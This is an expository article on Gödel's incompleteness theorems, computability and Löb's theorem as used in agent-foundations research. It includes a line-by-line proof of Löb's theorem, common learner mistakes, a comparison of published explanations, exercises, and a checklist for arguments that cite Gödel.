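# Logic, Provability and Computability for Agent Foundations

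## The logic in question and how it entered the study of agents

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealized reasoners and decision-makers, with the aim of understanding advanced AI. Researchers typically study a machine that is part of the world it reasons about. It may have to predict other programs, some of which are predicting it, or judge a rewritten version of itself. Many of the field's early tools came from mathematical logic, especially the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing in the 1930s on the limits of formal proof and mechanical computation.

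### Formal theories and proofs

A formal theory consists of a precisely specified language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, such as modus ponens, which yields B from A and A → B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* also requires an algorithm that determines whether a given sentence is an axiom. Logicians call such a theory axiomatizable. A machine can use this algorithm to check whether a list of formulas is a proof.

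Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order axiom system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, for the successor s(x) of a number x (the next number), for addition and for multiplication. A weaker theory called Q, or Robinson arithmetic, supplies the basic axioms: zero is not a successor, distinct numbers have distinct successors, every number except zero is a successor, and four equations govern addition and multiplication. The two for addition are x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y). PA adds induction, which is one axiom for every formula φ(x):

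[φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(s(x)))] → ∀x φ(x)

That makes infinitely many axioms, but a routine check recognizes each of them.

Q is enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2. In the formal language, 1 is s(0) and 2 is s(s(0)). The second addition equation gives s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0) + 0). The first gives s(0) + 0 = s(0), so s(0) + s(0) = s(s(0)).

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so it is trivially complete. Soundness implies consistency, because a contradiction is never true. But a consistent theory can be unsound, as an example using Gödel's second theorem will show.

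### Sentences and proofs as numbers

PA has no vocabulary for sentences or proofs, so Gödel coded them as numbers. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* works through Gödel's own scheme, which first gives each symbol a number, such as 1 for the symbol 0 and 5 for the equals sign. The string "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, whose terms are then used as exponents on successive primes: 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Since a number has only one factorization into primes, anyone can recover the string from 2430. A proof gets a code in the same way, with the codes of its lines as the exponents. The resulting numbers are very large, but the argument only requires that the translation be mechanical in both directions.

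Properties of strings now become properties of numbers. In this scheme, a number codes a variable exactly when it equals 2^(12 + 2y) for some y. Being a proof is a more complicated property of the same kind, so there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) that is true exactly when p codes a PA proof of the sentence with code x. If ⌜φ⌝ is the numeral for φ's code, then □φ abbreviates the sentence ∃p Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝). *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warns that this abbreviation is slightly misleading, because □φ contains only the numeral for φ's code and not φ itself.

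### True, provable, and "provable" as a sentence

Let φ be the sentence ∀x∀y (x + y = y + x), the commutative law of addition. Three different claims involve it.

- "φ is true" is a claim about the natural numbers. It mentions no axioms, and it is correct.
- "PA ⊢ φ" is a claim about PA, which someone makes from outside the theory: there is a finite PA proof whose last line is φ. This is also correct. Hetzl (2026), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, derives the law by three inductions, first for 0 + x = x, then for s(x) + y = s(x + y), then for the law itself.
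- □φ is a sentence in the language of arithmetic, as φ is. It can appear as a line in a PA proof or as part of a longer sentence such as □φ → φ. Here □φ is true, because the proof exists and has a code. PA proves □φ too, since checking that a particular number codes a proof is a finite calculation.

Weak axioms can fail to prove even simple true sentences. Q, for example, does not prove φ, the commutative law of addition. To show this, Hetzl adds two objects, a and b, to the natural numbers. Each is its own successor, a plus anything is a, and b plus anything is b. With suitable values for the other sums and for products, every axiom of Q holds in this structure, yet a + b = a while b + a = b. Anything Q proves must hold in every structure where its axioms hold, so Q cannot prove φ. If the box meant provability in Q instead of PA, □φ would therefore be false even though φ is true.

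The distinction between ⊢ φ and □φ is harder to keep track of, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains it before proving anything about agents. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ. People who trust PA accept every instance of the reflection principle, □φ → φ, but by Löb's theorem PA proves an instance only when it proves φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the theorem to a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952.

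### Computable functions and the halting problem

A function is computable if some program returns its value after finitely many steps. Hetzl makes this precise by starting from zero, the successor function and the functions that return one of their inputs. Three operations build the other computable functions from these: composition, primitive recursion (which computes the value at y + 1 from the value at y) and minimization, which searches through 0, 1, 2 and so on for the first number that meets a condition. If the search never succeeds, the function has no value at that input. Turing machines and the other general models of computation compute exactly the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are all the functions a mechanical procedure can compute.

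We cannot do without the searches that never end, because no mechanical list of programs that always halt covers every computable function with a value at every input. Suppose f₀, f₁, f₂, … were such a list, and let g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Then g is computable and always has a value, but it differs from each fₙ at the input n, so it is missing from the list. Logicians call this argument diagonalization.

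The same technique shows that no program can decide, for every program p and input x, whether p halts on x. Suppose a program H could. Let D be a program that takes the text of a program p and runs H to check whether p halts on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is run on its own text, it therefore halts only if H said it would not, and loops only if H said it would halt. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

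A machine can still list all the programs that halt, by running every program side by side, a few more steps each round, and writing down each one as it stops. The set of halting programs is therefore listable (or recursively enumerable) but not decidable. The theorems of PA are also listable, since a machine can go through all finite strings and check which are proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia identifies this gap between listing and deciding as the abstract core of Gödel's first theorem. If PA were sound and complete, one could settle any halting question by listing proofs until one showed that p halts on x or that it does not. Completeness would guarantee that such a proof exists, and soundness that its conclusion is true. Since halting is undecidable, PA is incomplete if it is sound.

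### The diagonal lemma

Gödel's own proof produces a specific sentence that the theory cannot settle, and for that he needed self-reference inside arithmetic. A self-printing program, or quine, uses the same device. Here is one in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked by %r. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which is the program's own text. The program avoids infinite nesting because it stores the template once and uses it twice. Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem generalizes this trick. In any general-purpose language, a programmer can write a program that reconstructs its own source code and then computes whatever the programmer likes from it.

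The diagonal lemma is the version for sentences. Let T be a theory containing Q, and let A(x) be a formula with one free variable. Then there is a sentence D such that

T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The construction of D uses the computable function that sends the code of any formula χ(x) to the code of χ(⌜χ⌝), the sentence obtained by substituting the formula's own code for x. Let ψ(x) be the formula "A holds of the value of this function at x", and let D be ψ(⌜ψ⌝). Unpacking D gives "A holds of the code of ψ(⌜ψ⌝)", and ψ(⌜ψ⌝) is D. The theory T can verify this unpacking because Q can already carry out any particular computation. The formula ψ corresponds to the Python template, and its code corresponds to the quoted copy.

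The lemma is not paradoxical in itself. Hetzl applies it to the formula "x is even" and gets a sentence that is true exactly when its own code is even, so its truth depends on the coding scheme. The lemma shows that D is provably equivalent in truth value to the statement that D has property A, but not that the two have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore advises caution about the common description of D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has property A.

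### Gödel's two theorems

By the first incompleteness theorem, if a theory T is consistent and axiomatizable and contains Q, then there is a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. T can contain Q in translation, so the theorem also applies to set theory, whose language has no symbol for addition.

The proof applies the diagonal lemma to "x is not provable in T" to obtain a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G, where the box now refers to proofs in T. Suppose T proves G. Then T can verify that proof, so T ⊢ □G. But by the equivalence, T also proves ¬□G, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, a consistent T does not prove G.

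The other half, that T does not prove ¬G, requires more than consistency. If T is consistent and proves ¬G, then T ⊢ □G even though no proof of G exists. T would then prove that some number codes a proof of G, while also refuting this for each particular number. This is a defect but not a contradiction, so Gödel's 1931 paper excluded it with an extra assumption, ω-consistency.

J. Barkley Rosser removed the assumption in 1936 by changing the sentence. Rosser's R is provably equivalent to "for every proof of R there is a refutation of R with a smaller code". Suppose T is consistent. If T proves R by a proof with code p, then no number below p codes a refutation of R. T proves this case by case, and so refutes R. If T refutes R by a proof with code r, then no number up to r codes a proof of R, and T again proves this case by case. T therefore proves that any proof of R has a refutation with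 a smaller code, namely r, and so T proves R. Both cases contradict the consistency of T.

The theorem fails without its hypotheses. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is consistent, complete and contains Q, but no algorithm can list a set of axioms for it. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete axiomatization, but it does not contain Q.

By the second incompleteness theorem, if T is consistent and axiomatizable and contains Q together with induction for formulas of the form "there is a number that passes a given finite check", then T does not prove ¬□⊥. Here ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ is the arithmetical sentence expressing T's consistency. The extra induction, which PA includes, lets T carry out the first half of the proof above, so T ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If T also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and therefore G, which a consistent T cannot do.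 The theorem depends on the choice of box. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if one expresses consistency with Rosser's modified notion of proof, T can prove the resulting sentence.

If PA is consistent, adding □⊥ to it as an axiom gives a theory that is consistent but unsound. It is consistent because PA does not prove ¬□⊥, and unsound because □⊥ is false.

### Why students of agents took this up

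An AI system is a program, and a sentence of arithmetic can express what a program does. Suppose one program must decide whether to cooperate with another whose source code it can read. It could run the other program, but two programs that simulate each other in full may never finish, and no algorithm detects every such case in advance. It could instead search for a proof in PA of what the other will do. If the other does the same, each search appears to depend on the other's result, which Levine compares to an infinite regress. This circularity may not prevent the programs from reaching a decision, because the diagonal lemma shows that a sentence can be equivalent to a claim about its own provability without any regress.

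Self-modification raises a related problem. A machine that hands control to a successor needs grounds for believing that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. If both reason in PA, that belief is a form of the reflection principle. Even the simplest instance of this principle, □⊥ → ⊥, amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

Much of the early work came from people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The main steps were these:

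- 2013: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied "tiling" agents, which approve successors that reason and choose as they do. The draft's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, credits two MIRI workshops with refining the results.
- 2014: Work on program equilibrium via provability logic showed that programs searching for proofs about each other can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.
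- 2015: Reflective oracles offered a way to answer questions about machines that consult the same oracle, by randomizing where a fixed answer would contradict itself.
- 2016: Logical induction gave a computable method for assigning evolving prices, which act like probabilities, to sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted.
- 2018: *Embedded Agency* collected the field's problems around the picture of an agent that is part of its environment.

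The tiling question first arose for agents that must prove their actions meet a criterion, where Löb's theorem posed serious obstacles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up the question for agents that maximize expected utility.

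## Proving Löb's theorem and choosing an explanation of it

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then PA proves φ. The converse follows by propositional logic, since φ implies □φ → φ. PA therefore proves the reflection principle □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it can already prove. The proof of Löb's theorem takes twelve short lines, given the diagonal lemma and three facts about □.

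### The three derivability conditions

For all sentences A and B:

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A.
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3.** PA ⊢ □A → □□A.

D1 holds because PA can check any particular proof. D1 applies only to theorems, so it does not give PA ⊢ A → □A for every A. Gödel's sentence G is a counterexample. If PA is sound, G is true and has no proof, so G → □G is false and PA does not prove it.

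D2 expresses the fact that proofs can be chained. A proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line. PA can describe this operation on codes and prove that it works.

D3 is D1 carried out inside PA, and it takes the most work to prove. Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* omits the full argument from its chapter on these theorems, *The Unprovability of Consistency*, and puts the length at about a dozen pages. In outline, □A has the form "some number passes a certain finite check". If a number passes, PA can run the check and so prove that some number passes, and PA can prove this general fact about itself. Löb (1955) obtained D3 in this way in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, from four conditions in a 1939 textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays.

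The three conditions do not define provability. *The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) gives the example of reading □A as "the code of A equals itself". Every boxed sentence is then a theorem, so all three conditions hold. Löb's theorem still holds for every box that meets the conditions, including boxes like this one that do not express provability.

### The proof, line by line

Suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x is provable, then φ" to get a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ. PA then proves each of these lines:

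| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | D1 on line 2 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | D2 on line 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | D2 on line 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | D1 on line 10 |
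| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ. They show how to turn a proof of ψ into a proof of φ by unpacking ψ into □ψ → φ, adding the proof of □ψ that D3 supplies, and applying modus ponens. The assumption enters only at line 8, where it turns line 7 into □ψ → φ. This is the right-hand side of line 1, so ψ follows.

Line 11 needs the most care because it applies D1 to ψ. This is valid only because lines 1 to 10 make up a PA proof of ψ, which requires □φ → φ to be a theorem of PA. If we had merely supposed □φ → φ for the sake of argument, we could not have inferred □ψ.

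### Gödel's second theorem from Löb's, and back

Since ¬A is equivalent to A → ⊥, the consistency sentence ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the reflection principle for ⊥. If PA proves this sentence, Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of φ gives PA ⊢ ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. It is easy to miss that the negation can be rewritten this way. A reader of Patrick LaVictoire's 2015 lecture notes, *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, commented on the announcement post that they had spent 15 minutes on this step without seeing what Löb's theorem had to do with it. LaVictoire replied with the equivalence and agreed that the notes needed another sentence there.

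The reverse route gives a second proof of Löb's theorem. Suppose again that PA ⊢ □φ → φ, and let T be PA with ¬φ added as an axiom.

1. PA proves the contrapositive, ¬φ → ¬□φ. Since ¬φ is an axiom of T, T proves ¬□φ.
2. T is inconsistent exactly when PA proves φ, because deriving a contradiction from ¬φ is a way of proving φ. PA can prove this equivalence, so T can too.
3. T therefore proves that T is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem T is inconsistent, and so PA proves φ.

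This is not circular, because the second theorem can be proved without Löb's. One such proof uses Gödel's sentence G, and another uses a program. Let Z be a program that searches the proofs of T for a proof that Z never halts, and halts if it finds one. (Kleene's recursion theorem lets Z refer to its own code.) If Z halts, then T proves that Z never halts. But T also proves that Z halts, by tracing the finite run, so T is inconsistent. Hence, if T is consistent, Z never halts. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so if T proves its own consistency, it also proves that Z never halts. Z then finds that proof and halts, so T is inconsistent.

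Jessica Taylor's proof from computability theory, listed among the readings on the Alignment Forum page *Löb's theorem*, combines these two arguments. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users* (Fenner, 2007) had earlier based proofs of both theorems on facts about programs and mathematical systems. The approach replaces most of the box manipulation with an argument about a search, but it still needs the same kind of fact as D3. T has to prove that if Z halts, then T proves that Z halts, and showing this takes the same laborious argument.

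### Henkin's question and Curry's paradox

Löb was answering Leon Henkin, who in 1952 asked readers of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* whether a formula that expresses its own provability is provable or independent. In the notation used here, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence H with PA ⊢ H ↔ □H.

The reasoning that settles Gödel's sentence does not settle H. Since H is equivalent to □H, it is true if it is provable and false if it is not, and neither case is contradictory. Henkin did not ask whether H might be refutable. Halbach and Visser suggest this is because refuting H would mean proving ¬□H, and with it PA's consistency.

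Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula one uses to express provability. Kreisel accepted any formula P(x) such that PA proves P(n) exactly when PA proves the sentence with code n. Henkin suggested a simple pair of examples, which Halbach and Visser reconstruct:

- Build a sentence with code q that reads "q = q, or the sentence with code q is provable". It applies the formula "x = q, or x is provable" to its own code. PA proves it at once, from q = q.
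- Build a sentence with code q that reads "q ≠ q, and the sentence with code q is provable". It applies the formula "x ≠ q, and x is provable" to its own code. PA refutes it at once.

Both formulas meet Kreisel's condition, because they can differ from ordinary provability only at q, and each is true of its own q exactly when that q is provable. In a 1954 review, Henkin objected that "x is provable or equal to q" expresses a different proposition from "x is provable", even though it is true of the same numbers, and that the question about the standard formula remained unanswered.

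Löb settled whether Henkin's sentence is provable, both for the standard formula and for any other that meets the conditions. One half of H ↔ □H is □H → H, so by Löb's theorem PA proves Henkin's sentence H, which is therefore true. The second formula above must violate at least one condition, since PA proves its reflection principle for a sentence that PA refutes. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem in Coq*, a talk on checking the theorem with the proof assistant Coq, likewise finds Kreisel's notion too weak to yield all the conditions. The proof is short and mechanical once one assumes the conditions, and the hard part is finding a formula that meets them.

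The first version of Löb's paper applied the method only to Henkin's sentence. The referee suggested the general theorem and also the paradox that now appears at the end of the paper, which logicians call Curry's paradox. Let S be the sentence "If S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that S is true. Then, as S states, if S is true, Santa Claus exists. So, under this supposition, Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is S, so S is true, and Santa Claus exists.

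The sentence ψ in the proof is S with "provable" in place of "true" and φ in place of the claim about Santa Claus. The paradox can go from "S is true" to S because that step is valid for every sentence. The corresponding step for provability in PA is not generally available, so the proof of Löb's theorem has to assume □φ → φ. If some arithmetical formula behaved like truth, PA would prove its reflection principle for every φ. The formula would also meet D1 to D3, so by Löb's theorem PA would prove every φ. *The Unprovability of Consistency* concludes that no consistent theory of this kind can have such a formula, which is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetical truth is undefinable in arithmetic.

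### Mistakes learners make

Reading "PA ⊢ □φ → φ" as "if PA ⊢ φ, then φ is true" is a mistake. Suppose PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, and let φ be "6 is prime". Then the second claim is correct. The first is false, because if PA proved □φ → φ, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that 6 is prime.

Readers argued over this example in the comments on *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 illustrated version of the proof. One of them claimed that nobody could prove "if PA proves that 6 is prime, then 6 is prime", because PA does not prove that 6 is prime. Larry D'Anna proved the implication by arguing that whatever PA proves is true of the natural numbers, so if PA proved that 6 is prime, 6 would be prime. D'Anna added that the set theory ZF proves the corresponding implication for each sentence of arithmetic. D'Anna was right that an implication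 with a false antecedent can be proved, but the two were talking about different theories, and the objector's instinct was sound for proofs in PA.

**Concluding that PA proves everything.** By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved □φ → φ for every φ would prove every φ. If PA is consistent, it does not prove □⊥ → ⊥, so Löb's theorem gives no proof of ⊥. The 2023 discussion *Why do the Sequences say that Löb's Theorem shows...* concerns a claim in Yudkowsky's essays that a system cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent. The questioner doubted that such a system would prove both a sentence and its negation without a further assumption. Victor Novikov replied that no further assumption is needed, because a system with the reflection principle for all sentences has it for both A and ¬A, and Löb's theorem then yields both.

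It is a mistake to conclude from Löb's theorem that PA doubts its own theorems. Whenever PA proves a sentence φ, it also proves the reflection principle for φ, □φ → φ. For example, PA proves the commutative law of addition, so it also proves that if the law is provable, then the law holds. PA fails to prove □φ → φ exactly when it does not prove φ. Even then, if PA is sound, it does not prove the negation, □φ ∧ ¬φ, because no sentence is both provable in PA and false.

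Learners often reduce the theorem to a slogan, such as the title of the post *Löb's theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness*. The slogan is correct, but it already follows from Gödel's second theorem, which shows that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove "if ⊥ is provable, then ⊥". Löb's theorem covers every sentence P, showing that Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P" only when it proves P.

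**Turning the theorem into an implication inside PA.** Yudkowsky's post ends with a puzzle that relies on this mistake. By the deduction theorem, if PA plus an extra axiom X proves Y, then PA proves X → Y. Löb's theorem seems to take us from □C → C to C, so it seems that PA ⊢ (□C → C) → C for every C. This is propositionally equivalent to ¬□C → C, which means that every sentence without a proof is true. Since there is no proof that 2 = 1, it would follow that 2 = 1.

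The deduction theorem requires a derivation of C in PA with □C → C added as an axiom. Löb's theorem does not provide one, because it applies only when PA itself proves □C → C. For example, if C is ⊥, the extended theory is PA plus the claim that PA is consistent. If PA is sound, so is this theory, so it does not prove ⊥.

Yudkowsky wanted solvers to name the step of the proof that breaks, which is step 8 of the ten in the drawings and line 11 in the table above. If □C → C is only added as an extra axiom, line 10 shows that the extended theory proves ψ. The box still means provability in PA, so D1 no longer applies. Some readers objected that the flaw lay in misusing the deduction theorem, and that there was no need to look for it in a valid proof. D'Anna gave both answers and judged both correct. The first is quicker to check, but the second shows what the assumption "PA ⊢" does in the proof.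 IssaRice's *Eliezer Yudkowsky's Löb's theorem puzzle* rewrites the puzzle with explicit turnstiles, which is a good habit for anyone who finds it confusing.

There is a correct version inside PA, with a box on each side:

PA ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

Löb's theorem can be used to prove its own formalized version, the sentence □(□φ → φ) → □φ, which we call S. Suppose, in PA, that □S and □(□φ → φ) hold. D3 gives □□(□φ → φ). From this and □S, D2 gives □□φ. From that and □(□φ → φ), D2 gives □φ. So PA ⊢ □S → S, and PA ⊢ S follows by Löb's theorem. One commenter on the puzzle found this formula on Wikipedia and asked why one could not remove the outer boxes from both sides. The reply was that the proof would then need X → □X where it now uses □X → □□X, and X → □X is not generally true.

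### Which explanation to read

| Explanation | What it covers | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's cartoon guide | Löb's theorem, in ten drawn steps | the three conditions, stated in words | the construction of the self-referential sentence |
| LaVictoire's notes | Löb's theorem, then its uses at MIRI, with short courses on model theory and modal logic | some experience of proofs and programming | at first, a reason to model AI systems as formal theories |
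| Taylor's proof from computability | Gödel's second theorem by way of a halting program, then Löb's by way of PA plus ¬φ | Turing machines | the argument that the theory can reproduce the reasoning |
| Schwarz's chapter | both theorems in numbered lines, then the version of Löb's theorem inside PA | coding and the diagonal lemma, from earlier chapters | the dozen pages behind D3, and any use in the study of agents |

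Schwarz's chapter is the best of these for someone who wants to use the theorem, because it states the condition behind each step, and most mistakes come from applying a condition where it does not hold. The computability proof is better for a programmer who wants to see why the theorem is true before working with the box operator. It is harder to say which readers the other two suit.

The cartoon guide is more rigorous than it looks. In the Yudkowsky (2020) copy, the "ingredients" A1, A3 and A2 are D1, D2 and D3, and the ten steps make a complete proof if one grants these and the sentence L, "If a proof of L exists, then C". Where a textbook would prove the diagonal lemma to obtain L, the guide gives an English paraphrase about substituting a phrase into itself. The drawings blur the distinction between ⊢ and □, which the puzzle depends on. They show PA as a smiling face with a speech bubble,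 and a claim about provability as a bubble inside a bubble. One commenter objected that this makes PA ⊢ □X look like PA ⊢ applied twice. Another noticed that the justification of step 9 omits step 8, an error that remains in the 2020 copy.

In the 2022 post *Open technical problem*, Andrew Critch called the guide the best attempt so far at making the theorem intuitive, but "still quite confusing". Critch blamed the nested implications in the sentence ψ and asked for a proof that refers to itself as a whole, the way a document refers to "this document". Critch acknowledged that one can already build such a proof using Löb's theorem. The open problem was to build it without relying on the traditional argument, which would still require the reader to understand ψ.

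According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), LaVictoire's notes instead set out to explain why so many of the institute's papers cite Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955. The papers cite it because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. The notes open with an AI that must decide whether to build a successor with stronger deductive powers. Readers of the post questioned this scenario more than the logic.

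Several people asked why an AI should correspond to a formal system. LaVictoire answered that AIs that do are easier to analyze, and compared this to looking under the streetlight first. He added that many of the results still hold with randomness and limits on proof length. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not show that real systems will reason by proof, and LaVictoire did not claim that it did.

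A sharper objection was that the first AI need only prove that *if* its own reasoning is reliable, then so is its successor's. LaVictoire took this to mean an agent whose formal theory includes the assumption that the theory itself is consistent, and replied that any such theory is inconsistent. Aatu Koskensilta explains why in the 2023 discussion. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence A equivalent to "PA plus A is consistent". PA plus A then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

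Another reader pointed out that the objector had meant something weaker, and the objector agreed. The proposed agent acts when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then this action is good". This rule is fine if PA is sound, and it is equivalent to acting when PA plus ¬□⊥ proves that the action is good. But that stronger theory cannot prove its own consistency either, so the problem returns for a successor that reasons in it. LaVictoire had already mentioned that PA plus a consistency axiom "would have the same difficulty".

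### Three exercises

Assume throughout that PA is sound.

**1.** Which of these sentences are true, and which does PA prove? Here G is Gödel's sentence and H is Henkin's.

- (a) □(2 + 2 = 4) → 2 + 2 = 4
- (b) □(7 is even) → 7 is even
- (c) □G → G
- (d) □H → H

*Answer.* All four are true, because PA proves only truths. By Löb's theorem, PA proves exactly those whose right-hand side it proves, which are (a) and (d). G is true, but that makes no difference because PA does not prove it.

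**2.** A program M goes through all PA proofs in order and halts if it finds a proof that M halts. Does M halt? (*Explaining Löb's theorem using Turing machines* poses the question for proofs in the set theory ZFC.)

*Answer.* Yes, M halts. Let A be the sentence "M halts". PA can verify how M works, so PA ⊢ A ↔ □A, which makes A a Henkin sentence. In particular, PA ⊢ □A → A, so PA ⊢ A by Löb's theorem. The proof of A is therefore somewhere in the list, and M reaches it rather than searching forever, even though searching forever might seem equally coherent.

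**3.** Can PA prove of any sentence A that A has no proof in PA?

*Answer.* No. Suppose PA ⊢ ¬□A. An implication follows from the negation of its antecedent, so PA ⊢ □A → A. Löb's theorem then gives PA ⊢ A, and D1 gives PA ⊢ □A. PA would then prove both □A and ¬□A, so it would be inconsistent. When A is ⊥, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

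## Checking a claim that cites Gödel's theorems

Writers have drawn conclusions about religion, physics, minds and AI from Gödel's theorems, often by ignoring one of the theorems' hypotheses. The logician Torkel Franzén collected and corrected many examples in *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to its Use and Abuse* (2005). One, from internet discussions, is the claim that the Bible is either inconsistent or incomplete. Richard Zach notes in a review of the book that the Bible is not a formal system of arithmetic, so the theorems don't apply to it. Other mistakes are harder to see, and going through the hypotheses in order helps to find them.

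### Six questions

1. Which theory is meant? The theorems apply to formal theories. A person or a neural network is not one, so the argument must specify a set of sentences to put in the theory's place.
2. Can a machine list the axioms? Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the first theorem as "No consistent system capable of arithmetic can be deductively complete". The set of all true arithmetical sentences is a counterexample. The omission does little harm there, because Ganguly applies the theorem to algorithmic agents, whose outputs a machine can list.
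3. Does the theory contain enough arithmetic? Q is enough for the first theorem, and the usual proofs of the second need some induction. Alfred Tarski showed that the first-order theory of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, is complete and decidable. The natural numbers are among the reals, but no formula of that theory picks them out.
4. Does the argument assume that the theory is consistent, or sound, and what justifies the assumption? Gödel's proof yields "if T is consistent, then G is true", not G outright.
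5. Which sentence does the theory leave undecided? There is always a definite answer, since one can construct G mechanically from a description of T.
6. Does the conclusion concern that sentence? If not, the argument needs a further step, or it is only an analogy. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) is a good model here, because it offers its comparison with Gödel as a "historical analogy" and denies that its results are corollaries.

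The sixth question can be hard to settle. Freeman Dyson and Stephen Hawking argued that physics can never have a complete theory, since such a theory would contain enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply. Franzén replied that the theorem shows only that the arithmetical part is incomplete, and this implies nothing about how fully the theory describes the physical world. Zach agreed but thought the dismissal was too short, because much depends on what counts as a physical statement and what it means for a physical theory to be complete.

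### "Some truths can never be proved"

Noema's *The Mind Is More Than A Machine* credits Gödel with proving that some truths lie "outside the realm of what can be deduced using symbolic logic or computation". The claim fails at the first question because it doesn't specify a theory. Any sentence that is unprovable in one theory is provable in another, such as one that includes the sentence as an axiom.

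That reply is easy to give, but some sentences that a system cannot prove also have convincing proofs outside it. For one example, we write a number in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well. We replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1, then replace every 3 by 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than a hundred million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this. Similarly, PA cannot prove its own consistency, but Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936 using a stronger form of induction.

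Part of the claim is correct. If the set theory ZFC is consistent, it does not prove some arithmetical truths, even though it is more than enough for ordinary mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that mathematicians could not prove these truths by methods they now regard as unproblematic. This limit applies to today's axioms, and people may later find good reason to accept new ones.

### Completeness and incompleteness

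Gödel also proved a completeness theorem, in 1929. It states that any sentence true in every structure satisfying a set of first-order axioms can be proved from those axioms. "Complete" here describes the rules of logic, which can prove everything that follows from the axioms, whereas in the incompleteness theorem it describes the axioms themselves, which neither prove nor refute some sentences. People who report that "Gödel proved logic incomplete" have usually confused these two meanings.

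Both theorems apply to PA, and together they explain how G can be true and unprovable. Since PA does not prove G, the completeness theorem implies that there is a structure where PA's axioms hold and G is false. This structure has extra elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, and one of them satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of G". That element does not code an actual proof, because it is not an actual number. The structure with a and b that showed that Q cannot prove the commutative law works in the same way.

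### "Löb's theorem forbids self-trust of any kind"

Löb's theorem only keeps a consistent theory from proving instances of its own reflection principle for sentences it does not prove. PA still proves that Q is consistent and that any finite list of PA's own axioms is consistent. Stronger theories can prove the reflection principle for PA. The theorem also does not directly restrict trust that comes in degrees, such as the probabilistic self-trust of logical inductors.

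Even if a theory did prove its own consistency, the proof should not reassure anyone who doubted the theory. As *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

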